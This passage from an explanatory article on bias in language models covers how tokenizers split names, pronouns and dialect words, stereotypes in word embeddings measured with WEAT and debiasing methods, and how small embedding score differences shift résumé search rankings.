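| Average at the output | −0.027 | −0.100 | −0.213 | 0.081 |

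Nearly all of the average comes from Qwen. With eight models, 23 of the 32 combinations of model and task had a positive gap. The last row matters most for applicants because it applies the same score to the probabilities from which the model would choose its answer. In that row, the fellowship gap is too small to distinguish from zero, and the split names do better in hiring. An employer therefore can't tell from a gap in the middle of the network which candidate the model will favour.

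The gaps are not due to just a few names. Nayeem and Rafiei subtracted the average gap in the setup pairs from the gap in the test pairs, which removed 73 to 97 percent of the test gap, depending on the task. This is partly because Qwen has large gaps in both halves. But when they shuffled the tasks within each model, the setup gaps predicted the test gaps much less accurately, so the pattern is also specific to the task.

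They then intervened in the network by computing, for each task, a vector pointing from the unfavourable adjectives towards the favourable ones. They added it to the model's vector for one name, subtracted it from the vector for the other, and asked the model to choose between the two candidates. Then they swapped the names and compared the results. The choice shifted as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral. This shows that the model uses the information that NameTrace measures, but not where that information came from. The intervention didn't change how the names were split, and it would presumably work just as well on two single-token names.

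Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting causes the gaps, since they couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text. This is a serious weakness in the matching. If two names are equally common in Florida but only one is a single token in three separate vocabularies, that name is very likely more common on the web, which would mean the training text also contained more about people who have it. The finding is still useful to anyone who swaps names in a paired test, as audits of hiring software do. Token count may confound such a test, and a tester can remove this confound by choosing names that the model's tokenizer splits into the same number of tokens.

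### The effect of having a token

Isolating a token's own effect requires knowing how the same model would have turned out without that token. Training a second model for every token would take far too much compute, but in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate the effect from a single model.

Byte-pair encoding adds tokens roughly in order of frequency until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If that size is 32,000, the string that came 31,990th has its own token, while the string that would have come 32,010th remains in two pieces, even though the two are about equally common. Economists call a comparison across an arbitrary cutoff like this a regression discontinuity design, and use it, for example, to compare students who just passed an exam with students who just failed.

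Lesci and colleagues continued the list of merges past the cutoff to see which strings would have come next. They trained a model with the normal vocabulary and measured the average log-probability it gave to each string in the places where the string actually occurs. Then they fitted this equation to a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff:

log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × T

T is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 otherwise. The function f, a straight line in the main analysis, captures the gradual decline from more to less frequent strings. ψ is the jump that remains at the cutoff, which is the effect of having a token.

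In a small model with 57 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and strings just outside had −10.60. This difference of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or 2.7 times. A perfect model would show no difference, because it would give a string the same probability however the tokenizer cut it. After an early drop, the difference grew during training in the small model and didn't appear to decrease in the larger ones.

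This is good evidence that splitting has an effect of its own, although the models were small and trained only on English, and the estimate applies to strings near the cutoff. The effect could be even smaller in commercial models, which are far larger. The estimate also covers only how likely a model is to produce a string. A model may be less likely to write "Emilee" where the name belongs, and might replace it with a more common spelling, without rating Emilee's job application any lower.

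### Newer pronouns

Pronouns make a more practical test, because using the wrong one misgenders a person. Some people who identify as neither male nor female use newer English pronouns such as "xe", "ze" or "ey" instead of "he", "she" or "they". In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) examined how byte-pair encoding splits these pronouns. "He", "him", "she", "her" and "xe" are single tokens, but "xem" becomes "x" and "em", and "xirself" becomes "x", "ir" and "self". The forms of "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens per word, and the newer pronouns average 1.87.

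The researchers gave models a sentence stating a person's pronouns, followed by one with a blank, and checked which pronoun the model gave the highest probability. Pythia-70M, a very small open model, was right 97 percent of the time for "he", 72 percent for "she" and less than 1 percent for "xe". To find out how much of the difference was due to splitting, they gave each form of "xe" its own token and trained the model further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced a tenth of the pronouns with forms of "xe". They trained another copy on the same biographies with the original tokenizer.

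| Pythia-70M | Correct use of "xe" |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.7% |
| Further training, original tokenizer | 14.5% |
| Further training, own tokens | 37.8% |
| Training only the embeddings, original tokenizer | 16.8% |
| Training only the embeddings, own tokens | 53.6% |

The training text was the same, so the rise in accuracy from 14.5 to 37.8 percent came from the new tokens. The trained model also preferred ungrammatical sentences, such as those with "the" or "these" before the pronoun, in only 27 percent of cases with the new tokens, compared with 89 percent with the original tokenizer. But even the best result, 58.4 percent after training on equal amounts of old and new pronouns, was well below the usual accuracy for "he". Training only the embeddings lowered accuracy for "he" from 97 to 85 percent.

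Larger models can use a pronoun correctly even when the tokenizer splits it. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ran an updated version of the same kind of test, in which GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet chose the right form of the newer pronouns in 93 to 100 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V3 was right in 1 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the pronoun, but it also got only 21 percent right for "he", which is a single token, so the format of the question may have caused some of its errors. With a few worked examples in the prompt, and no change to the tokenizer or the model, its scores for the newer pronouns rose to between 73 and 97 percent.

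Tang and colleagues also asked models to infer a person's gender from the pronoun in a sentence. When a sentence paired a woman's name with "he", Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 42 percent of the time. The model relied on the name's usual gender and overrode the pronoun, which no tokenizer splits. Filling a gap is also easier than using a pronoun consistently in free text. The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that nearly all the models it covers tend to replace newer pronouns with "he" or "she".

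Models can also handle a pronoun badly because its spelling is too common. *GRUFF* (2026) compares how models handle several gender-neutral pronouns in German. They do much worse with "en" than with "xier", though both are probably rare as pronouns in training text. The suggested reason is that "en" is also the ending of most German verbs and part of many other words, so its token already has other uses. "Xier" is a more unusual string but has no competing meaning. If this explanation is right, giving every pronoun a single token would not be enough, because the token would also have to be distinctive.

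### Token counts across English dialects

Dialects differ from the standard in more than spelling, so splitting is only one of several possible reasons a model might serve their speakers worse. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) followed English dialects from the tokenizer through training to the finished model, using texts that exist in both a dialect and standard American English. One collection pairs tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by people. For another, software converted stories and conversations into five dialects by fixed rules.

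A tokenizer might have one token for "building" but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. On the tweets, all seven tokenizers in the study used more tokens per word for African American English than for the standard version. The average difference was 0.07, or about 70 extra tokens per 1,000 words, which is much smaller than the difference for Hindi or Khmer.

In the converted texts, Appalachian English, African American English and Chicano English needed more tokens than the standard, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. The dialects ranked in the same order for every tokenizer. Yang points out that this order roughly follows the average incomes of the groups who speak them. This could easily be a coincidence, since the comparison covers so few dialects and uses the income of Singaporean immigrants as a proxy for that of Singaporean English speakers. A simpler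 explanation for the low counts is that some dialects leave out words that the standard requires. The conversion rules may also exaggerate such omissions, since no speakers of the dialects wrote these texts.

### Replacing tokens with single characters

Yang tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both standard and African American English. All eight scored lower on the African American English versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 91.1 percent of the standard versions and 88.0 percent of the African American English versions when it could reason step by step.

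To test whether the tokenizer caused the lower accuracy, Yang fed nine smaller open models the same problems one character at a time. This requires no change to the models because their vocabularies include single letters. "Building" and "buildin'" then both become eight tokens, so neither has the advantage of a ready-made token. If splitting at the time of use were the cause, the gap should disappear. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

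Yang also measured the models' uncertainty about the next token as they read each problem. It was higher for the African American English version in 93 percent of pairs, both with normal tokens and with single characters. Yang writes in the introduction that switching to single characters narrowed this gap, but in the results that it did not. This inconsistency doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

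Yang also randomly deleted, inserted or swapped letters in the standard versions, changed their capitalization, and translated the problems into other languages. These changes lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 points, while African American English lowered it by 3.09. Random errors presumably split words at least as much as dialect spellings do, so here too, extra tokens alone are unlikely to explain the larger loss.

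Switching to characters cannot rule out every effect of tokenization. The models were trained entirely on normal tokens, so any harm from splitting dialect words could already be in their parameters. To test that, a researcher would have to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers. Yang trained no models, but Ovalle and colleagues ran a small test of this kind for pronouns.

### Training signals and reward models

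Yang examined what existing models would learn from the same problem written in two dialects. For each text, the training procedure computes a gradient, a list of the small changes to the model's parameters that would make the text more predictable. The cosine similarity between gradients averaged 0.35 for the same problem in two dialects, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15 percent of the letters in a standard English problem had almost the same effect as changing the dialect, with a similarity of 0.36.

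The models also predicted African American English less well. The average loss, which is the negative log-probability per token, was 0.56 higher, so the typical token was about 1.75 times less probable. The gradient result shows that a text's form influences the gradient more than its subject does, at least among problems from one benchmark, which share a format. It doesn't show that a model learns less from the dialect. To judge that, it would help to know how similar the gradients of two unrelated problems in African American English are, and how well models perform after training on problems in the dialect.

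Later in training, many developers use a reward model, a separate model whose scores teach the chatbot which answers to give. Yang gave ten reward models the same problem and correct answer in both versions. A model that judged only the content would score both the same. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference, but not in a consistent direction. On average, they favoured standard English for programming problems and African American English for logic and planning, though these differences were all small. One reward model from the research institute Ai2 favoured standard English when built on a base model and African American English when built on a version trained to follow instructions.

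Yang then had the reward models score isolated tokens as answers to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. Tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that occurred only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". This suggests that reward models don't simply penalise dialect words wherever they appear, but it is weak evidence of a preference for the dialect, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question. The scores also don't measure what a model assumes about the people who speak a dialect, which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested directly in 2024.

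### What splitting can explain

The evidence that splitting itself does harm is strongest when a model must produce a rare string. Small models assign a lower probability to a name or pronoun that lacks its own token, and adding new tokens helped Pythia-70M use "xe" correctly. Splitting also explains why some dialects need extra tokens, though these cost little. It explains at most part of the lower accuracy on African American English, and no one has yet measured how much.

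A model that associates one name with violence and another with quietness must have learned this from sentences containing the names or their pieces. Token numbers are only labels, so the way a tokenizer splits the names cannot explain the difference.

As with languages, a lack of training text may cause both splitting and unequal treatment, and so explain much of the apparent link between them. A model trained on little text about people with a certain name may fall back on what it has learned about similar names, or about the group that the name suggests. If a developer only added the missing tokens, their embeddings would start untrained and would have to be learned from the same texts as before.

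## Stereotypes stored in word embeddings

An embedding starts as a list of random numbers, so whatever it later reflects about a name or a job comes from the training text. Researchers first studied this closely in word2vec, a program that Google released in 2013. Word2vec produces one fixed vector per word, which makes it much easier to examine than a chatbot.

### How word2vec arranges words

Word2vec slides a window along the text, covering perhaps five words on each side of the current word. In its most common version, the model learns to predict which words appear in the window. Each word has one vector for when it is in the middle, w, and another for when it is a neighbour, c. The model uses their dot product to estimate the probability that a pair really occurred in the text:

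P(real pair) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c))

For each real pair, training adjusts both vectors to raise this probability. It then picks a few random words as false neighbours and lowers the probability for those. After billions of adjustments, "nurse" and "midwife" have similar vectors because both occur near "hospital" and "patient", even if they rarely occur together. Window size affects which words end up with similar vectors. HIIG's *How to identify bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), an explainer from a Berlin research institute, gives the example of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words, Hogwarts is close to other fictional schools, and with five it is close to characters such as Dumbledore.

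If "she" occurs near "nurse" more often than near "surgeon", training makes the vector for "nurse" more similar to the vectors for other words that occur near "she". The training procedure cannot distinguish an association that is part of the meaning of "nurse", such as "hospital", from one that reflects a fact about society, such as "she".

Counting word pairs would link "nurse" more strongly to "male" than to "female". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find unusual. Word2vec still places "nurse" closer to "female", since it learns from all the contexts in which each word occurs.

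### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known measure of such patterns, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), adapts a psychological experiment called the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are usually faster when flower names share a response key with pleasant words than when insect names do. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity.

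The test uses four lists of words. X and Y are equally long lists of target words, such as two groups of occupations. A and B are lists of attribute words, such as male and female terms. The association score of a single word w is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

A positive score means that w is closer to A. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target list and subtracts one total from the other:

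s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

The effect size, d, divides the difference between the two lists' average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y

It runs from −2 to 2, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

Suppose A contains "he" and "man", B contains "she" and "woman", and all the vectors have two dimensions and a length of about 1. The table gives the cosines for two occupations.

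| | he (1, 0) | man (0.8, 0.6) | she (0, 1) | woman (0.6, 0.8) | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.54 = 0.41 |
| nurse (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.71 − 0.93 = −0.22 |

"Engineer" is closer to the male words and "nurse" to the female ones. Two words are too few for a test, so suppose X also contains "programmer" (0.30) and "scientist" (0.10), and Y also contains "librarian" (−0.15) and "teacher" (0.13). The average is 0.27 for X and −0.08 for Y, a difference of 0.35. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the six scores, 0.224, gives an effect size of 1.56.

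The permutation test then checks how often a random division of the same words produces such a difference. Six words can form two lists of three in 20 ways. The p-value is the share of these divisions with a larger test statistic than the real division. Only the division that swaps "scientist" and "teacher" has a larger one, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. A stricter convention also counts the real division, which gives 0.10.

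With 25 words in each list, there are over 100 trillion possible divisions, so Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 at random, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value from the curve. This account comes from the supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), which extends the test to whole sentences.

The effect size is easy to misread. If all six scores in the example were a tenth as large, it would still be 1.56, because the standard deviation would shrink too. With only "engineer" and "nurse", it would be 2, however small the difference between their scores. The test also compares the two lists only with each other. "Teacher" is in the list with the lower average, yet its own score is on the male side.

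### What the test found

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a similar method that learns from counts of how often words occur near each other. They used vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, so they could not pick words to suit the result. In each row below, the first target list was closer to the first attribute list.

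| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 |
| Men's names, women's names | Career, family | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.24 |

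The embeddings reproduced every human bias the researchers tested, and word2vec vectors trained on Google News gave similar results. The researchers also tested names from a field experiment on hiring. In that experiment, employers invited applicants with European American names to interviews 50 percent more often than applicants with identical résumés and African American names. In the embeddings, the European American names were again closer to pleasant words. This doesn't show that software using the embeddings would make the same decisions as the employers.

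Some of the associations match official statistics. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation word's association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States.

### A century of American text

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, published in a journal the following year, used embeddings to study the past. They compared nine sets of vectors, each trained on books and other texts from one decade of the twentieth century. Their measure uses distances instead of cosines:

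gender bias of w = |w − m| − |w − f|

Here m and f are the average vectors of the male and female words, so a positive value means w is closer to the female words.

The average bias of occupation words moved towards women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of those jobs in the census rose. A given bias also corresponded to about the same share of women whichever decade the text came from. For example, a bias of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12 percent female.

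Word embeddings also show changes in the gender and ethnic associations of adjectives, which a census cannot record. Words for intelligence, such as "logical", became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words for appearance showed no significant trend. The gender associations of adjectives changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. In 1910 the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 the stereotype had changed, and they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive".

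Published books may not represent what most people thought at the time. The method also left out Black Americans, because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans. The match with the census makes the broad trends credible, but Garg and colleagues warn against relying on the ranking of individual words.

### The gender direction and its removal

To remove gender stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the part of each vector that carries gender. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, showed that one direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. They called this the gender direction, g, and scaled it to a length of 1.

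The dot product w · g, called the projection, measures how far a word lies along this direction. To remove it from a word that should be neutral, they subtracted that part of the vector and rescaled the rest:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

In the two-dimensional example, "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man" both point in the direction (−0.71, 0.71). The projection onto this direction is −0.48 for "engineer" and 0.26 for "nurse". Removing this projection turns both vectors into (0.71, 0.71), which is equally close to "he" and "she".

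Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component. A further step makes every neutral word equally distant from both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

To check the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues had software generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y". The share of analogies that at least half of the human raters judged to contain a gender stereotype fell from 19 percent before the removal to 6 percent afterwards. The vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

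### Why the grouping survives

Removing the gender direction made "engineer" and "nurse" identical in the example only because the vectors had two dimensions. Real word2vec vectors often have 300, so removing one direction leaves 299. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the remaining dimensions still contain gender information. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words before the removal, excluding words gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort their altered vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original gender grouping for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the removal.

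They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender association correctly 88.9 percent of the time. Another method, which concentrates gender in one coordinate during training so that users can drop it, hid the association even less well, and classification accuracy was 96.5 percent.

The reason is visible if the similarity of two words, w and v, is split into two parts:

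w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + (similarity in all other directions)

Removing the gender direction deletes only its contribution to the cosine similarity between two words, which is usually tiny. In the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, the average absolute projection of an occupation word onto the gender direction was 0.08. For two words with projections of 0.08, the gender direction contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their cosine similarity. After the removal, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because these words share many other neighbours in the text.

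The clusters the algorithm recovered may partly separate sport from clothing and family life. The most male words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female ones included "bra" and "breastfeeding". This possible difference in subject matter weakens the claim that the leftover pattern is purely stereotype. But a résumé classifier that learns to prefer the male cluster's vocabulary could still favour men without using any explicitly gendered words.

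Later methods remove more of the gender information. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) describes one from 2020 that repeatedly trains a classifier to predict gender and removes the direction the classifier uses. The method targets information that a linear classifier can find, so other patterns may remain.

### The analogy dispute

Word2vec became famous for solving analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" The usual program looks for the word d with the highest value of

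cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, king)

and returns "queen". The same procedure completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", an example that Bolukbasi and colleagues put in their title. But the program never returns a word from the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, changed the code to allow it.

| Question | Input words forbidden | Input words allowed |
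|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

With the rule in place, the program could not return the unbiased answer "doctor", so the absence of that answer was no evidence of bias. The rule also produced many of the program's correct answers. Without it, accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74 to 21 percent, often because the program answered that man is to king as woman is to king.

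Bolukbasi and colleagues disclosed the rule in an appendix and generated their 150 rated analogies with a different formula, which searches for pairs of words. That formula has its own arbitrary settings. They searched only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist", ranked 51,839th. Nissim and colleagues got "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "woman" as the counterpart of "doctor", depending on the size of the vocabulary and how similar the two words had to be.

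Selective reporting made the problem worse. In the first version of another 2019 paper, the researchers accidentally ran a query about race backwards and still reported a biased result. In a later version, they reported "warzone" as the answer to a question about Muslims, although Nissim and colleagues found that it ranked 7,172nd on average.

The rule doesn't explain why "homemaker" was the closest remaining word, so the analogy may still reflect a stereotype, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases and recommend other ways to measure them.

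### Choosing the word lists

WEAT avoids the forbidden-word problem, but its results depend on the word lists used. For the same names from the hiring experiment, the effect size was 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another. Both results show bias in the same direction, but a less careful tester could try many lists and publish the most striking result. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites another reason for caution, a 2019 mathematical proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

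In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues trained separate embeddings on English tweets from 99 countries in 2018. In countries where women had more political power relative to men, words about government were closer to female words. This association accounted for 28 percent of the variation between countries in an index of political equality. Four random word lists, used as a check, accounted for at most 7 percent, so the result is unlikely to come from the method alone. It doesn't show whether language affects politics or the reverse.

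### When accurate associations are unfair

One defence of embeddings is that they describe society correctly, and that changing them only hides the problem. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), an early version of a paper by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, gives the example of a historian who uses old job advertisements to infer whether men or women did a certain job. Removing the gender associations would destroy information the historian needs. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan would rather constrain how a system uses what it has learned.

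The correlation of 0.90 with employment statistics supports this defence, but Garg and colleagues found that the match is partly indirect. They compared each occupation's bias in the embeddings with women's share of the job and with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female it was. In a regression that included both, only the ratings were a significant predictor. The embeddings therefore seem to follow stereotypes more closely than actual employment. The defence also doesn't apply to the pleasantness of names, which is not a matter of fact.

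Even a correct association can lead to unfair treatment if software applies it to an individual. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science doctoral students that finds two web pages, identical except for the names John and Mary. If the search uses an embedding that links men's names with computing, it could rank John's page higher. The proportion of women in computing is irrelevant, because the pages already show that John and Mary are both students in the field.

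A program can also exaggerate a correct association. Turkish uses the same pronoun for men and women, and in 2016 Google Translate translated two Turkish sentences as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Suppose 60 percent of doctors are men. A program that has to guess the pronoun will be right most often if it always writes "he", but its translations will then contain no female doctors. A fairer program could give both versions or ask the user.

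### What remains useful

These results apply to older systems. HIIG noted in 2021 that most modern technology no longer used GloVe. Today's language models adjust each embedding to its context, so a WEAT score for word2vec doesn't show how a current chatbot treats a nurse or an engineer.

Word2vec remains a good tool for studying a collection of texts because researchers can train it from scratch on that collection alone. *Sexist textbooks* (2024) uses it to measure gender stereotypes in 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) applies WEAT to embeddings from dozens of languages.

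Researchers still look for directions inside newer models. The vector that Nayeem and Rafiei used to shift a model's choice between two candidates, which points from unfavourable to favourable adjectives, extends the idea of the gender direction. Klein and colleagues trained a Dutch version of BERT and found a gender direction in its context-dependent vectors. They then gave the model short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and checked whether the word for the profession fell on the male or female side. When a sentence like this one contradicted the stereotype, the word often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun. Much larger models may use the pronoun better, but the experiment shows that context doesn't automatically override an association learned in training.

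## Embeddings of whole passages, and search that ranks people

In a language model, a step called attention adjusts the vector for "plumber" according to the words around it. In each layer, the model computes a weight for every token that the current token can draw on, multiplies those tokens' vectors by their weights, and adds the results to the current token's own vector. Real models also transform the vectors, but a simplified version shows the effect.

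Suppose again that the vectors have two dimensions, with "he" at (1, 0), "she" at (0, 1) and "nurse" at (0.50, 0.87). The first name Dakota, which both men and women have, starts at (0.71, 0.71), so its cosine with each pronoun is 0.71. If a sentence calls Dakota a nurse and attention gives "nurse" a weight of 0.4, the name's vector becomes (0.91, 1.06), and its cosine with "she" rises to 0.76. If the sentence instead calls Dakota an engineer, and "engineer" is at (0.96, 0.28) and gets the same weight, the cosine with "she" falls from 0.71 to 0.60.

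An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, measured such shifts in four open models, using prompts of the form "Dakota is a nurse. Is Dakota male or female?" These models read from left to right, so only the second "Dakota" can draw on "nurse". Occupations that mostly women do moved names towards the female side of a gender direction, and those that mostly men do moved them towards the male side. In three of the models, clearly male or female names moved less than ambiguous ones.

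Klein and colleagues found that in their Dutch BERT model, the vector for a job title can stay on the male side of the gender direction even when the title follows "she". How often this happens depends heavily on the form of the title. The table shows how often the title's side matched the person's gender in their 5,148 test sentences. A job is stereotypical if most of its workers share that person's gender.

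| Person in the sentence | Stereotypical job | Other job |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, general job title | 60% | 9% |
| Woman, title with a feminine ending | 97% | 83% |

When a woman had a typically male job and a general title, the title's vector was on the male side 91 percent of the time. A feminine ending, as in "directrice" (female director), affected the vector far more than a pronoun or noun stating her gender. The general titles were originally the male forms, so the result partly reflects Dutch grammar. Klein and colleagues also examined only one direction in the job title's vector. The model could encode the worker's gender in another direction, or in the vector for "she". The model was also small and trained on only 508 books.

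### One vector for a whole passage

A search program compares whole documents, so it needs one vector for each. A text-embedding model usually produces this vector by averaging the token vectors from its last layer. A model that processes text from left to right can instead use the last token's vector, which depends on all the text before it. Most systems then scale the vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity.

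Predicting the next token doesn't teach a model to give similar passages similar vectors. Developers therefore train it further on queries paired with passages that answer them. As Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, explain, this training moves matching texts closer together and pushes other texts further apart. A common formula for the error that training reduces is

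loss = −log [e^(s⁺/t) / Σ e^(s/t)]

Here s⁺ is the cosine between the query and the matching passage, and the sum covers that passage and all the others in the comparison. The setting t controls how much small differences in cosine affect the loss. If t is 0.1 and the cosines are 0.7 for the match and 0.6 and 0.5 for two other passages, the loss is 0.41. If training raises the match's cosine to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.17.

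Any feature that helps to identify the match reduces the loss. Names are very useful for this, because a question about Marie Curie and the passage that answers it usually both contain her name. This is probably one reason text-embedding models give names so much weight. That weight helps people search an encyclopedia, but when an employer searches for an accountant, it can let candidates' names affect their ranking.

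### How a small penalty costs a place

Search software usually embeds all documents in advance. When a query arrives, the software embeds it, computes its cosine with every document, ranks the documents by this score and returns the top ones. In recruitment, the query can be a job advertisement and the documents résumés. The table shows a hypothetical search that shortlists the three highest-scoring of five candidates.

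| Candidate | Score | Score after changing only C's name |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| B | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| C | 0.724 | 0.721 |
| D | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| E | 0.715 | 0.715 |

C loses third place to D because of a difference of 0.003. The same penalty would have made no difference to A. In Wilson and Caliskan's experiment, résumés from the advertised occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than résumés from other occupations, so the range of scores that matters can be narrow.

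The same score penalty reduces a candidate's chance of being shortlisted by a larger proportion when the cutoff is stricter. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a few candidates lose 0.003 because of their names. If the search shortlists the top half, their chance of a place falls from 50 to 44 percent, a loss of about an eighth. If it shortlists the top tenth, their chance falls from 10 to 7.6 percent, a loss of about a quarter. If it shortlists the top hundredth, the loss is about a third.

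### Association tests on sentences

The word-association test from 2017 compares fixed vectors, so researchers had to adapt it for models whose vectors depend on context. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* describes the first widely used version. According to *MABEL* (2022), it inserts each word into a plain template such as "This is a nurse" and uses the original formula to compare the vectors of the resulting sentences. The templates are meant to add no meaning.

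The newer models appeared less biased on this test than older ones, but the results changed unpredictably with the choice of words and templates, possibly because even the words "This is" affect the vector, and do so differently for common names than for rare ones. The results may therefore not hold beyond the sentences in the test.

Test results also depend on whether a word is encoded alone or in a sentence. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) compares vectors for isolated words with vectors for the same words inside sentences. On a test of whether a model associates men more strongly than women with competence, one model's effect size was 1.00 for isolated words and −0.94 for words in sentences. A tester who reported only one of these numbers could claim a large bias in either direction.

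Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the templates with sentences that people had written. They collected Reddit comments from 2014 that contained the test words, and computed each word's vector in many of these comments. Even with five words in each of the four lists and two sentences per word, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to choose one sentence for every word. Each choice gives its own effect size. Guo and Caliskan drew 10,000 combinations for each test and took a weighted average:

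combined effect = Σ (vᵢ × dᵢ) / Σ vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size of one combination. The weight vᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of two variances, one for the uncertainty within that combination and one for the spread between combinations.

They found evidence of all the biases they tested for in the four models, but the size varied greatly with context, and some results were in the opposite direction. In a test comparing Mexican American women with European American men, the combined effect was 1.51 for ELMo and −0.32 for GPT-2. Context also affected how BERT filled in blanks. It completed "Men excel in" with "science" and "Women excel in" with "sports", but chose "wit" for both when the sentence was about what a man or woman "is known for".

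Using natural sentences avoids artificial templates, but it makes the results depend on what Reddit users wrote about in 2014. Statistical significance also means little here, because researchers can draw as many combinations as they like, and with 10,000 of them even a tiny average effect would probably be significant. The spread of the results is more informative because it shows whether a bias appears in most contexts or only in some.

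Languages with grammatical gender add another confound. In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, and articles and adjectives agree with them. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, point out that context-dependent vectors mix this grammatical information with social stereotypes. An association test on Spanish job titles could therefore count ordinary grammar as prejudice.

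### When the same name counts for more than the same plot

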